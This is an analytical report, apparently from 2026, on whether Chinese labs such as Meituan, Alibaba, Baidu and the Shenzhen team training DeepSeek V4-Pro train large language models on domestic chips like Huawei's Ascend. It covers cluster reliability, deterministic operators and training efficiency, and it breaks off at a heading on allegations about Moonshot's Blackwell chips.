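Kunlunxin's planned share listing could eventually produce better evidence, because a prospectus normally describes a company's products and main customers. Baidu said in January 2026 that Kunlunxin had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The listing was still in progress in August, 第一财经 reported.

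Until a prospectus appears, information about customers comes from Baidu, the press and bank estimates. Caijing, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Tencent had become a customer and ByteDance was considering the chips. DoNews' *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (2026) lists customers including China Merchants Bank, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo, and cites a bank's estimate that outside customers provided about 40% of revenue in 2025. TNW (2026) puts the share at over 50%. Neither figure shows how many customers train models on the chips.

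The listing also gives Baidu a stronger reason to promote Kunlun. The Straits Times cites a report in The Information that Kunlunxin was seeking a $50 billion valuation and had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned share purchases.

Baidu's newest chip, the M100, is for inference. According to 南方都市报's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026), a successor for both training and inference, the M300, is due in 2027, along with a supernode of 1,024 cards. Baidu says the supernode will support training models with 5 trillion parameters. Until the M300 arrives, the P800 remains Baidu's main chip for training.

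### Alibaba's first training on its own chips

T-Head started the Zhenwu project in 2020 to compete with Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs. In September 2025 The Information reported that Alibaba had been using its own chips to train smaller models since early that year, while both Alibaba and Baidu still used Nvidia chips for their most advanced models. The same month, a state television report revealed a cluster of 10,000 Alibaba chips at a data centre called Sanjiangyuan, according to 数智前线. The broadcast did not confirm that Alibaba trained models on that cluster.

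According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Flagship Model and Rebuilt Cloud Stack*, Alibaba launched the Zhenwu M890 for both training and inference in May 2026, and T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all kinds by then. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Expands AI Push With Model Update, New Chip* (2026) lists China Telecom as a customer that uses Zhenwu chips for both training and inference. China Telecom pre-trained its main recent models on Ascend, so it probably uses Zhenwu chips to train less prominent ones.

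### Qwen3.8 on a 64-chip supernode

On 23 July 2026 Alibaba said it had adapted its flagship model, Qwen3.8, to a supernode of 64 M890 chips and was offering the model to customers on that system. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba called the system the first supernode in China to run a model with more than 2 trillion, as 陈 (2026) reported in *阿里云：真武芯片超节点已成功适配Qwen3.8*. A switching chip connects the M890s at 800 gigabytes per second, and together they have about 9 terabytes of memory.

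This is enough for inference. The model's parameters take 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 2.4 at 8 bits, which leaves room for the stored context of users' conversations. For training, the parameters and optimizer alone would take about 38 terabytes, more than the combined memory of four of these supernodes, and the intermediate results would need more. The demonstration does not show that Alibaba could train Qwen3.8 on a system of this size.

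Alibaba does not appear to have said which chips it used to train Qwen3.8. It probably used mainly Nvidia chips, possibly including some in data centres abroad. If it had trained its largest model on the M890, it would have had good reason to say so in July, when it was promoting the chip. Instead it said it had adapted the finished model to the chip. This evidence is indirect, and Alibaba could have used Zhenwu chips for smaller parts of the work, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

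### Eddie Wu's statement about the next Qwen

On a 19 November 2026 earnings call, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that Qwen was already training its next-generation model on T-Head chips. 第一财经 and ifeng's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正使用自研芯片训练下一款新模型* (2026) both report the remark from that call. The remark is stronger evidence than a claim at a product launch, because a chief executive who misleads investors about the company's technology risks legal trouble. It also supports the view that Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 mainly on other chips, since Wu presented the use of T-Head chips as new for the next generation.

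Wu did not name the model. "Next-generation" suggests the successor to Qwen3.8, but Alibaba releases Qwen models in many sizes, and the one in training could be a smaller member of the next series. Wu also did not say whether Alibaba was using its Zhenwu chips for pre-training or only for later stages such as reinforcement learning, or whether it was also training the model on Nvidia chips.

Knowing the number of chips would help to narrow this down. At an MFU of 30%, 10,000 M890s would need between two and four months to do the computation for DeepSeek's V4-Pro pre-training, depending on whether the chip's true peak is 600 TFLOPS or half that. A cluster of this size could therefore pre-train a large model. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take at least 20 months, so a cluster that small would make sense only for a smaller model or a later stage of training.

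Alibaba was probably using the M890 or an older chip, because the M890's successor, the V900, was not yet in mass production. As of May, T-Head planned to launch the V900 in the third quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. ifeng reports that Alibaba now expects to start selling it in the first quarter and says a single cluster could have up to 500,000 cards. If Alibaba keeps to that schedule, it could move later Qwen training to the V900 during 2027, but a run already under way in November 2026 must have started on earlier chips.

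## Meituan's LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained on Chinese chips

Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026 and said it had pre-trained the model from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. By contrast, Baidu built ERNIE 5.1 from an earlier model that it had probably trained on Nvidia chips, and Alibaba has not said which chips it used to pre-train its largest model.

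LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, reports that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens, with no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. The rule for estimating the size of a training run gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as for DeepSeek's V3 and about the same as for V4-Pro. Huawei's Pangu Ultra took slightly more, but it is not a mixture-of-experts model and was trained on 8,192 chips. LongCat-2.0 was new in combining a very large mixture-of-experts model with a very large cluster of Chinese chips.

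Meituan called LongCat-2.0 China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware, as Shen (2026) reported in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. This is doubtful, because China Telecom had already reported training a 1.1-trillion-parameter TeleChat3 model on Ascend chips. Meituan could more easily defend the narrower claim that LongCat-2.0 was the first such model trained on a domestic cluster of 50,000 cards.

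### Why Meituan started in 2023

Meituan entered the field in 2023 by buying the AI start-up Light Year Beyond for about $281 million, according to Dotson (2026) in *China’s Meituan open-sources massive LongCat-2.0 AI model*. It began adapting its software to Chinese chips the same year, when Chinese companies had limited access to advanced foreign GPUs, 王 wrote in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. The team started with around a thousand cards and added more over time.

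Unlike iFlytek, Meituan could still buy some Nvidia chips. 数智前线 attributes its decision to train on Chinese chips to concern about supply and to its close relationship with Huawei. Meituan was one of the first companies to support Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system, and its chief executive, Wang Xing, had publicly backed Huawei's chip development. Meituan also had the money for a long project. In March 2026, Wang told investors that Meituan probably spent more on AI than any other Chinese company without a cloud business.

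An unnamed industry specialist thought this early start was probably the main reason for Meituan's success (赵, 2026, *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*). Meituan had about three years to work through the software problems, while DeepSeek had only a few months for its failed attempt with R2.

### Which chips Meituan used

In the model card, Meituan says only that it used "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, and a superpod is a supernode. Shen quotes an earlier wording that mentions "tens of thousands" of superpods. That must be a mistake for tens of thousands of chips, since 10,000 of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes would contain almost five times as many accelerators as Huawei sold in China in 2025.

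The chips were almost certainly Huawei's Ascend. Meituan wrote on WeChat that it had improved error handling in HCCL, Huawei's communication library, which works only with Huawei's chips. 数智前线 also learned from its sources that Meituan had trained the model on a cluster of 50,000 Ascend cards and was one of Ascend's largest internet customers.

Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX announced on 6 July, when Meituan published the weights, that LongCat-2.0 could run on their chips, according to 财新网's *美团大模型LongCat-2.0开源 国产芯片宣布完成推理适配* (2026). They had adapted it only for inference, so their announcements are little evidence of which chips Meituan used to train it.

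The exact Ascend model is less certain. xyzlabs explains in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that developers inferred the 910C from 64 gigabytes of memory per die and network links of 200 gigabits per second. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* gives about 60 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, citing a paper on Meituan's training software. But the 910B also has 64 gigabytes, so memory alone cannot distinguish it from the 910C.

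Huawei's Ascend 910C is the best guess for the chip Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0, though neither company has confirmed it. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical post, puts the size of a supernode at up to 48 machines. With eight 910C packages per server, 48 servers hold 384, the number in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. The newer Ascend 950 is unlikely because Meituan offered a preview of LongCat-2.0 in late April 2026, months before Huawei expected to supply 950 supernodes in volume.

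If the chips were 910Cs, "50,000" could mean packages or dies. 50,000 packages would require about 130 supernodes, and 50,000 dies would require about 65. Both are possible, since Huawei had more than 1,000 supernodes in place by September.

The phrase "trained entirely on domestic chips" probably describes only the model's own training, not every experiment behind it. Meituan's engineers had helped test mixed training on Nvidia and Ascend chips, so the company had access to both. Meituan does not sell accelerators, so it has less reason than Huawei or Baidu to exaggerate what they can do. It still benefited from the publicity, and its share price rose for four straight days after the release.

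### Do the numbers fit together?

Meituan reported a steady training speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. At exactly that speed, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which agrees with Meituan's statement that pre-training took more than a month. The computing time is then:

50,000 accelerators × 35 days = 1.75 million accelerator-days

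In the current model card, Meituan gives the total as "millions of accelerator-days". That slightly overstates 1.75 million, but the actual total may be higher because the cluster had more than 50,000 chips and probably ran below its steady speed at first. For example, 55,000 chips running for 40 days would total 2.2 million accelerator-days.

An early version of the card gave millions of accelerator-hours instead of tens of millions. The later version is right, since the calculation above gives 42 million hours. If the total had been 5 million hours, 50,000 chips would have finished training in just over four days, processing more than 8 trillion tokens a day.

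Reports also disagree about the amount of training text. 王 gives 30 trillion tokens, while 杨 gives "more than 30 trillion", which is compatible with Meituan's figure of more than 35 trillion. 王's figure probably comes from dropping "more than". Using 30 trillion would lower the estimated computation by about 14% and the estimated length of the run to 30 days.

The speed is also possible, since it works out to roughly 67 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic per card, well below the peak of any recent Ascend chip. These checks show that the figures are consistent, but Meituan supplied all of them.

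### Keeping 50,000 chips running

Faults often interrupt training on a cluster this large. Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, on 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would stop about once an hour. If redoing lost work and restarting took 15 minutes each time, the cluster would lose six hours a day.

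Meituan says it used three methods to cut average daily faults by more than 70%. In the example above, a 70% reduction would lower the lost time to less than two hours a day. Meituan gives no starting figure, so it is unclear how reliable its cluster became.

The first method was to handle communication faults better. Chips exchange data in group operations, and if one chip or cable stops responding, the other chips may have to wait until the operation times out. According to Tabbit, Meituan's software identifies the fault and switches traffic to another route. Engineers then repair the link, which returns to service only after a stress test.

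Meituan also made it possible to change the number of cards during a run. Suppose a cluster holds 100 copies of a model, each processing 1% of every batch, and a server in one copy fails. If the number of cards were fixed, the other 99 copies would have to wait for a repair or a spare server. Because it can change, they can continue and divide the failed copy's share of each batch among themselves, which makes each step about 1% slower. Once repaired, the copy receives the current parameters and rejoins the run.

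The third method was automatic recovery, in which software restarts the job without waiting for an engineer. This matters most for faults at night and failures that affect many machines at once.

"No rollbacks" probably means that Meituan's engineers never had to discard progress because the training itself had gone wrong. It cannot sensibly mean that they never returned the model to an earlier state, because restarting from a checkpoint after a hardware fault also does that. The wording about loss spikes could also cover spikes that went away without intervention. DeepSeek used almost the same words about V3.

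### Why the order of a sum matters

Some chips keep working but sometimes give wrong answers, a problem known as silent data corruption. This is more dangerous than a chip that stops working, which is easy to notice, because the errors can enter the model's parameters. These faulty chips are difficult to find, partly because even healthy chips do not always give identical answers to the same calculation.

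Ant's engineers ran into this problem when they moved a model between two kinds of chip, but it can also happen on a single chip. A chip has many cores that each calculate part of a sum. If the chip adds their results in the order they finish, that order can change from one run to the next, and so can the rounding.

A long sum shows how much the order can matter. In BF16, where 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, adding 1,024 ones can give two very different answers:

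- **One at a time.** The total rises normally to 256 and then stays there, because each further 1 disappears in rounding. The answer is 256.
- **In pairs.** The ones form 512 twos, the twos form 256 fours, and so on. BF16 can represent every intermediate result exactly, so the answer is 1,024.

The errors are far smaller in 32-bit sums, but the example shows why Meituan changed how its software adds numbers. It divided long sums into segments and added the numbers in a tree of pairs, as in the second method. This tends to add numbers of similar size together, so fewer small ones are lost to rounding. Meituan also raised the precision of other important calculations.

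### Using determinism to find a faulty chip

A deterministic operator fixes the order of its calculations, so the same input always produces the same bits. Meituan wrote its own deterministic operators for the main parts of the model, including the embedding (which turns tokens into lists of numbers), attention and the experts. According to 数智前线, a lab using Nvidia chips can usually take such operators from existing software.

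Meituan had already used this approach for LongCat-Flash, its 560-billion-parameter predecessor. The model card *LongCat Flash Chat* explains that deterministic computation makes experiments exactly reproducible and allows engineers to detect silent data corruption during training. In its simplest form, the check works like this:

1. The software gives two chips the same input and the same parameters.
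2. It compares their outputs bit for bit. If the operators are deterministic and both chips are of the same kind and healthy, the outputs match exactly.
3. If even one bit differs, a third chip repeats the calculation to show which of the first two is wrong.
4. The engineers remove the faulty chip and check whether its errors have reached the parameters.

If a fault flips the last bit of the number 1 in BF16, the result is about 1.008, which could easily pass for a rounding difference. Engineers using ordinary operators would have to allow for such differences and might ignore the fault, but deterministic operators let them treat any difference as an error.

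Repeating every calculation would double the computation needed for training, so a lab can practically repeat only a sample. Different groups of chips hold copies of the parameters that should be identical after each update, and comparing these copies takes less computation. The comparison misses errors that occur before the groups average their gradients, because averaging spreads the same error to every copy. Meituan lists bit-for-bit checks, parameter checks and detection of flipped bits among its methods, but doesn't say how many faulty chips they found.

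Determinism usually slows computation somewhat, because a core may have to wait for its turn in the fixed order. Engineers also still have to test operators separately for accuracy, because a badly written one can give the same wrong answer every time. Changing the number of cards changes how the software groups the gradients, so repeating a run exactly requires making the same changes to the card count at the same steps.

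### Getting more work from each chip

Meituan conceded that a single Chinese card was still slower than the world's best, though it considered the cards accurate enough for large-scale training. The chips also have less memory than the Nvidia chips most labs would choose, and that memory is slower. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model takes about 26 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. That would fill 400 dies with 64 gigabytes each.

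The engineers split the model in six ways. Besides data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, they used context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips. They needed a sixth method for the N-gram embedding, a table of 135 billion parameters that stores information about sequences of up to five tokens. The table takes up a lot of memory, but the chips only look up entries in it, which requires very little arithmetic.

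Meituan also saved memory by dividing the optimizer's data among the copies of the model, recomputing selected intermediate results and moving data off the chip when memory was about to run out. Using supernodes raised pre-training throughput by about 30%, according to Tabbit, because more traffic could travel over fast links.

The model's design also helped. LongCat-Flash introduced a shortcut that lets the chips do other calculations while tokens travel to their experts (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025), and LongCat-2.0 kept it. Both models also have "zero-computation experts", which return a token unchanged. Easy tokens can use more of these, so LongCat-2.0's active parameters vary from 33 billion to 56 billion.

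To handle long texts, Meituan modified DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects the most relevant earlier tokens. Those tokens are often scattered across the chip's memory, and fetching them separately wastes bandwidth. Meituan's version, described in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), selects some tokens from neighbouring positions so the chip can read them together. During inference, it can also reuse one layer's selection in the next layer. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of up to a million tokens.

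Meituan says that pipeline scheduling, memory savings and closer control of the chip's cores raised MFU "1.5 times" (提升1.5倍). Strictly, the Chinese phrase means an increase of 150%, but writers often use it to mean an increase to 1.5 times the original level. For example, an MFU of 10% would have risen to 25% on the strict reading and to 15% on the looser one.

Meituan does not appear to have published LongCat-2.0's MFU. xyzlabs says the model reached an MFU of over 30% and a 14% gain in the efficiency of key operators, but these figures seem to come from another project. 赵 gives both for a Shenzhen team's post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs.

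### How good the model was at release

Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with leading American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 73.8 | not given | 78.9 |
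| BrowseComp (web research) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 92.4 |

Meituan ran the LongCat-2.0 tests itself and took most of the other scores in the table from the developers' own reports. Test conditions may therefore differ, and LongCat-2.0's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is too small to mean much.

Outside opinion was similar but slightly less favourable. Developers judged LongCat-2.0 to be close to Opus 4.6 and behind Opus 4.8 as an agent, according to 快科技's *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026). In coding, they placed it slightly ahead of GLM-5.1, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, but behind GLM-5.2, released the same month.

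Developers also used the model heavily before they knew Meituan had made it. Meituan had offered the preview anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, and by the end of June it was among the three most used there. xyzlabs treats this as paid use and therefore a better test than a benchmark. But Tabbit describes Owl Alpha as free, so its popularity partly reflects the price.

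LongCat-2.0's general level of ability matters more than its exact ranking for judging the hardware. Undetected calculation errors are unlikely to have seriously damaged a model this capable.

### What is known about LongCat-2.5

Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026 and said it had again trained the model entirely on domestic chips. LongCat-2.5 has the same number of parameters as LongCat-2.0 and can also process images. Meituan published the weights about a week later, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026). The article also reports a score of 88.4 on Terminal-Bench, just behind Claude Opus 5. In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.5 mostly scored between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in May and July.

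Meituan probably started training LongCat-2.5 from LongCat-2.0's parameters rather than from random ones. It describes the model as building on LongCat-2.0, and the two are the same size and came out only four months apart. 秦 (2026) reported in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* that the additional training still included several trillion tokens in sequences of up to a million tokens.

Meituan again did not name the chipmaker, but it said the chips had little memory per card. That fits the 910C, which has 64 gigabytes per die, better than the Ascend 950DT, which has at least 96. Its engineers worked within this limit by arranging the training so that most exchanges of parameters and data stayed inside a supernode. China Telecom used the same principle for Xing4.

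In one test of fine-tuning on long texts, each card processed 86% more than with ordinary data parallelism. Ordinary data parallelism is a simple baseline, not the setup Meituan had used for LongCat-2.0, so training did not necessarily become 86% faster between the two models.

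## Post-training and smaller models on Chinese chips

Meituan reported pre-training a leading model from random parameters on Chinese chips. Other developers describe models as trained on Chinese chips when they did much less. Some started from a model another lab had already trained, and others trained only a small model or one part of a larger one.

The largest such case is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a research team had post-trained it on at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, as Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The team came from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (SLAI), the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. It updated all the model's parameters, which takes far more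 memory and communication than a method such as LoRA. But V4-Pro already had most of its abilities from pre-training, which DeepSeek probably did mainly on Nvidia chips.

### What the Shenzhen team trained

SLAI's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes two stages of training on operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The first stage, continued pre-training, started from a finished model and trained it to predict the next token in documents on the subject, mixed with general text. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 worked examples.

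The team did little training. It developed its method on the smaller V4-Flash, where one fine-tuning run used at most 231 million tokens (220 steps of 128 sequences, each up to 8,192 tokens long). DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Flash on about 140,000 times as many. The team left reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training at leading labs, for future work.

The number of chips may also be smaller than it sounds. The team's "NPUs" have 64 gigabytes of memory each, so each is a single die, or half of a 910C. If the Shenzhen government counted the same way, the 1,000 chips were about 500 complete 910Cs.

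### Where the time went in one training step

With openly available training settings, V4-Pro reached an MFU of only 11.67%. During a training step the engineers recorded, communication took 52.2% of the time the chips spent running operators.

| Source of communication | Share of communication time | Share of total operator time |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 36.7% | 19.2% |
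| Expert parallelism | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Expert parallelism added heavy overhead on DeepSeek's H800s but took relatively little time here because the links inside a Huawei supernode are fast. Combining results across chips took longer, and much of the pipeline time went to waiting for stages with more work.

The calculations were inefficient too. An Ascend core has matrix units, vector units and an engine that moves data through the chip's memory (*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, 2026). Sparse-attention operators took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, more than the two main types of matrix multiplication combined. The backward pass of sparse attention took 16.9% of that time, but the matrix and vector units were each calculating for only about 10% of the operator's running time. The tokens that sparse attention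 selects are scattered across memory, so the chip spent most of the operator's running time working out addresses and moving data.

Many other operators each did very little work. The recorded step included 206,503 operator calls, 40,063 of which only converted numbers between formats. These conversions took 6% of the calculation time, most of it spent reading and writing memory.

### How the team nearly tripled MFU

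The engineers raised V4-Pro's MFU to 34.22%, 2.93 times the starting figure. Several of the changes affected how they divided and scheduled the work:

- **Less tensor parallelism.** They split attention layers across two chips, where a simpler plan would have needed four, and did not split individual experts at all. This reduced the number of partial results that chips had to combine.
- **An interleaved pipeline.** They interleaved the layers to reduce idle time, as China Telecom had done for TeleChat3. They decided against a version of DeepSeek's DualPipe because it mainly hides expert traffic, which was not the main problem here. It also needs more memory, and the chips were already using up to 54.6 of their 64 gigabytes.
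- **Work during a wait.** Chips cannot send tokens to experts until they know how many tokens each expert will receive. The engineers used this delay to run the shared expert, which processes every token anyway.
- **Optimizer data in the server's memory.** They kept this data in the servers' ordinary memory and moved it to the chips in pieces. While a chip updates one piece, the next arrives and the previous one returns. The memory this frees can hold intermediate results that the chip would otherwise have to recompute.

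They also made the operators faster, partly with AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites an operator and tests it on real Ascend chips. The agent keeps a new version only if it passes an accuracy test and runs at least 2% faster.

In sparse attention, neighbouring tokens almost always select the same blocks of earlier text. The original operator fetched those blocks again for every token. The agent's version processes several tokens together, which made the backward pass 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

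The engineers also merged chains of small operations so that intermediate results could stay in the chip's fast internal memory. In one case, this cut the time for a simple calculation inside the experts from 1.48 seconds to 0.17 seconds per step.

No single change could have produced the whole improvement. The backward pass of sparse attention took about 8% of total operator time, so making it 1.24 times as fast saves less than 2% of that total. If the recorded step used the starting settings, removing all communication would have raised MFU only to about 24%, ignoring idle time, so the calculations also had to become faster.

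### A short stable run and better test scores

The team demonstrated stability on the smaller model, V4-Flash, but not on V4-Pro. It fine-tuned V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 dies, with no skipped steps or invalid numbers. The team doesn't say how many hours the run took, but it covered at most 839 million tokens, which would take just under four hours even at an MFU of 10%.

This is weak evidence about pre-training, which can take months on thousands of chips. At the per-chip rate of unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, counting all causes, a group of 128 chips would stop only about once every 16 days. A run of a few hours would probably finish without an interruption, even on much less reliable hardware.

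Continued pre-training and fine-tuning raised V4-Pro's average score on four operations-research tests from 70.16% to 77.33%, with four attempts allowed per problem. The largest gain, from 43.9% to 61.9%, was on a test of whether the model sets up a problem in a mathematically correct way. Its score on another test, OptiBench, hardly changed. Fine-tuning alone brought the average to 76.74%, so continued pre-training added little.

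V4-Flash gained more. With four attempts per problem, its average rose from about 70.1% to 78.9%, slightly above the much larger V4-Pro. The results show that the Ascend chips carried out useful training, but the gains probably came mainly from the examples the team prepared, which would probably have helped as much on Nvidia chips.

### GLM-Image and the claim about GLM-5

The Beijing lab Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, in January 2026. A 9-billion-parameter autoregressive part plans the image as a sequence of tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter decoder turns the plan into a picture.

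Zhipu called GLM-Image the first open-source multimodal model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which hold Ascend 910B chips, but did not disclose how many chips or how much computing the training took. The announcement from MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, describes Ascend training only for the autoregressive part of the model, so it is unclear what hardware was used to train the decoder. Zhipu had also started the autoregressive part from an existing language model, GLM-4-9B.

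Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), does not support another common belief, that Zhipu trained its much larger language model GLM-5 on Ascend. The report's chapter on Chinese chips covers only inference, describing how Zhipu compressed the finished model to fit on one Ascend server and wrote faster operators for it. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Zhipu trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. The rule for the size of a training run gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as for DeepSeek's V3.

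The misunderstanding may come from Zhipu's statement that it had adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms "from the first day". Adapting a model to a chip usually means preparing the finished model to run on it. FlagOS uses the word this way for the later GLM-5.2, which it prepared for inference on four makes of Chinese chip.

Two details of GLM-5's reinforcement learning suggest that Zhipu used Nvidia chips for at least part of the training:

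- Zhipu tested CUDA operators for selecting tokens in sparse attention. They made the model much worse within a few steps because they did not always give the same result, so Zhipu switched to a slower, deterministic PyTorch operator.
- The model generated its practice answers in FP8, which neither the 910B nor the 910C supports.

Zhipu wrote that the number of attention heads in DeepSeek's V3 suited the H800 but not other chips, and it used a third fewer in GLM-5. It made this change to generate answers faster and kept the amount of training computation the same, so the change does not indicate that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on other hardware.

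Zhipu probably did not pre-train GLM-5 on Ascend, though it could have used Chinese chips for smaller parts of the work. If it had trained its flagship on Ascend, it would have had a strong reason to announce it, as it did with GLM-Image a month earlier. It has a reason not to name Nvidia chips, because the US put it on the Entity List in January 2025. In June, four months after GLM-5 came out, Shen still knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips.

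### RoboBrain 2.5, BitCPM-CANN and Seed-OSS

BAAI, the Beijing academy behind FlagScale, compared Chinese and Nvidia chips more directly. It trained RoboBrain 2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model that helps robots judge distances and plan movements, once on 1,024 GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads and once on 512 Nvidia GPUs. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) reports that the two runs' final losses differed by no more than 0.62%.

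Both versions averaged 75.82 on five tests of spatial reasoning in images, but their scores on individual tests differed. The Nvidia version scored 44 against 36 at planning a complete movement without collisions, while the Moore Threads version scored 78.3 against 73.5 at estimating sizes and distances. A few training settings differed between the runs, so the chips may not explain all of these gaps.

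BAAI used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and described its starting point as a "robust vision-language foundation", so it probably began with trained parameters. That would make this another case of post-training. The comparison is good evidence that about 1,000 Moore Threads chips can train a small model accurately. It is weaker evidence about speed, because BAAI did not report how long either run took.

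The Beijing start-up ModelBest trained BitCPM-CANN, part of its MiniCPM family of small models, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The "CANN" in the name refers to Huawei's software for those chips. Each of the model's main weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, which is about 1.58 bits of information, so these weights can take up about a tenth of the memory they would need at 16 bits.

The title of the BitCPM team's technical report, cited in *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026), describes the training as "native", and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists the models as "full-pipeline". These terms suggest that ModelBest trained the model with three-valued weights instead of only compressing a finished one, but they do not establish whether training started from random parameters. Such training normally keeps a more precise copy of each weight so that small updates are not lost. The memory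 savings therefore mostly benefit inference, and a small model of this type is weak evidence of how Ascend would handle a large pre-training run.

Seed, the research division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, confirmed that it had completed pre-training of its open Seed-OSS series on Chinese chips, Chi and Xu reported in December 2026. They wrote that this gave ByteDance experience for larger training runs, but did not name the chipmaker or say how many chips it used.

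The first Seed-OSS model, released in August 2025, has 36 billion parameters, all of them active. ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 80% as many as for V3. If ByteDance did all of this on Chinese chips, it used them for a pre-training run comparable in computation to those of some leading models of late 2024. But the statement could refer to a later or smaller model in the series, and it does not cover the closed models behind ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao.

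## Labs that train on Nvidia, in China and abroad

Several companies that make leading Chinese models still appear to train mainly on Nvidia chips. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, has named the chips it used to train one of them. The public evidence on MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance mostly concerns older models, training software or chip purchases. Chinese labs have also rented newer Nvidia chips abroad, though a US rule has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026.

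### Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training run comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth less than for DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot used H800s in servers of eight, joined by NVLink, according to InfoQ (2025). Moonshot did not publish the number of chips or the length of the run. A cluster like DeepSeek's, with 2,048 H800s, would need about six weeks at an MFU of 40%.

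Moonshot reported no loss spikes. It credits its optimizer, a version of Muon that limits the size of attention scores. If the largest score reaches 400 and the limit is 100, the optimizer halves the parameters that produce each of the score's two factors, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot addressed the problem by changing the training method rather than the chips, as DeepSeek did with V4 and Huawei did with Pangu Ultra.

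K3 followed in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), so each token takes more than three times as much arithmetic as in K2.

The software Moonshot released with K3 suggests that it trained the model on Nvidia chips. Most of K3's layers replace ordinary attention with a method that keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. The simplest version updates the summary one token at a time, which makes poor use of a chip's matrix units. Moonshot's program FlashKDA processes 16 tokens together, which cuts the number of consecutive steps by a factor of 16. Moonshot wrote FlashKDA with CUTLASS, Nvidia's library for fast matrix multiplication, and uses the program for prefill and the forward pass in training, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot would have needed a different version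 to train on Ascend. The code is only indirect evidence, and it does not show how many Nvidia chips Moonshot had or where they were.

### Allegations about Moonshot's Blackwell chips

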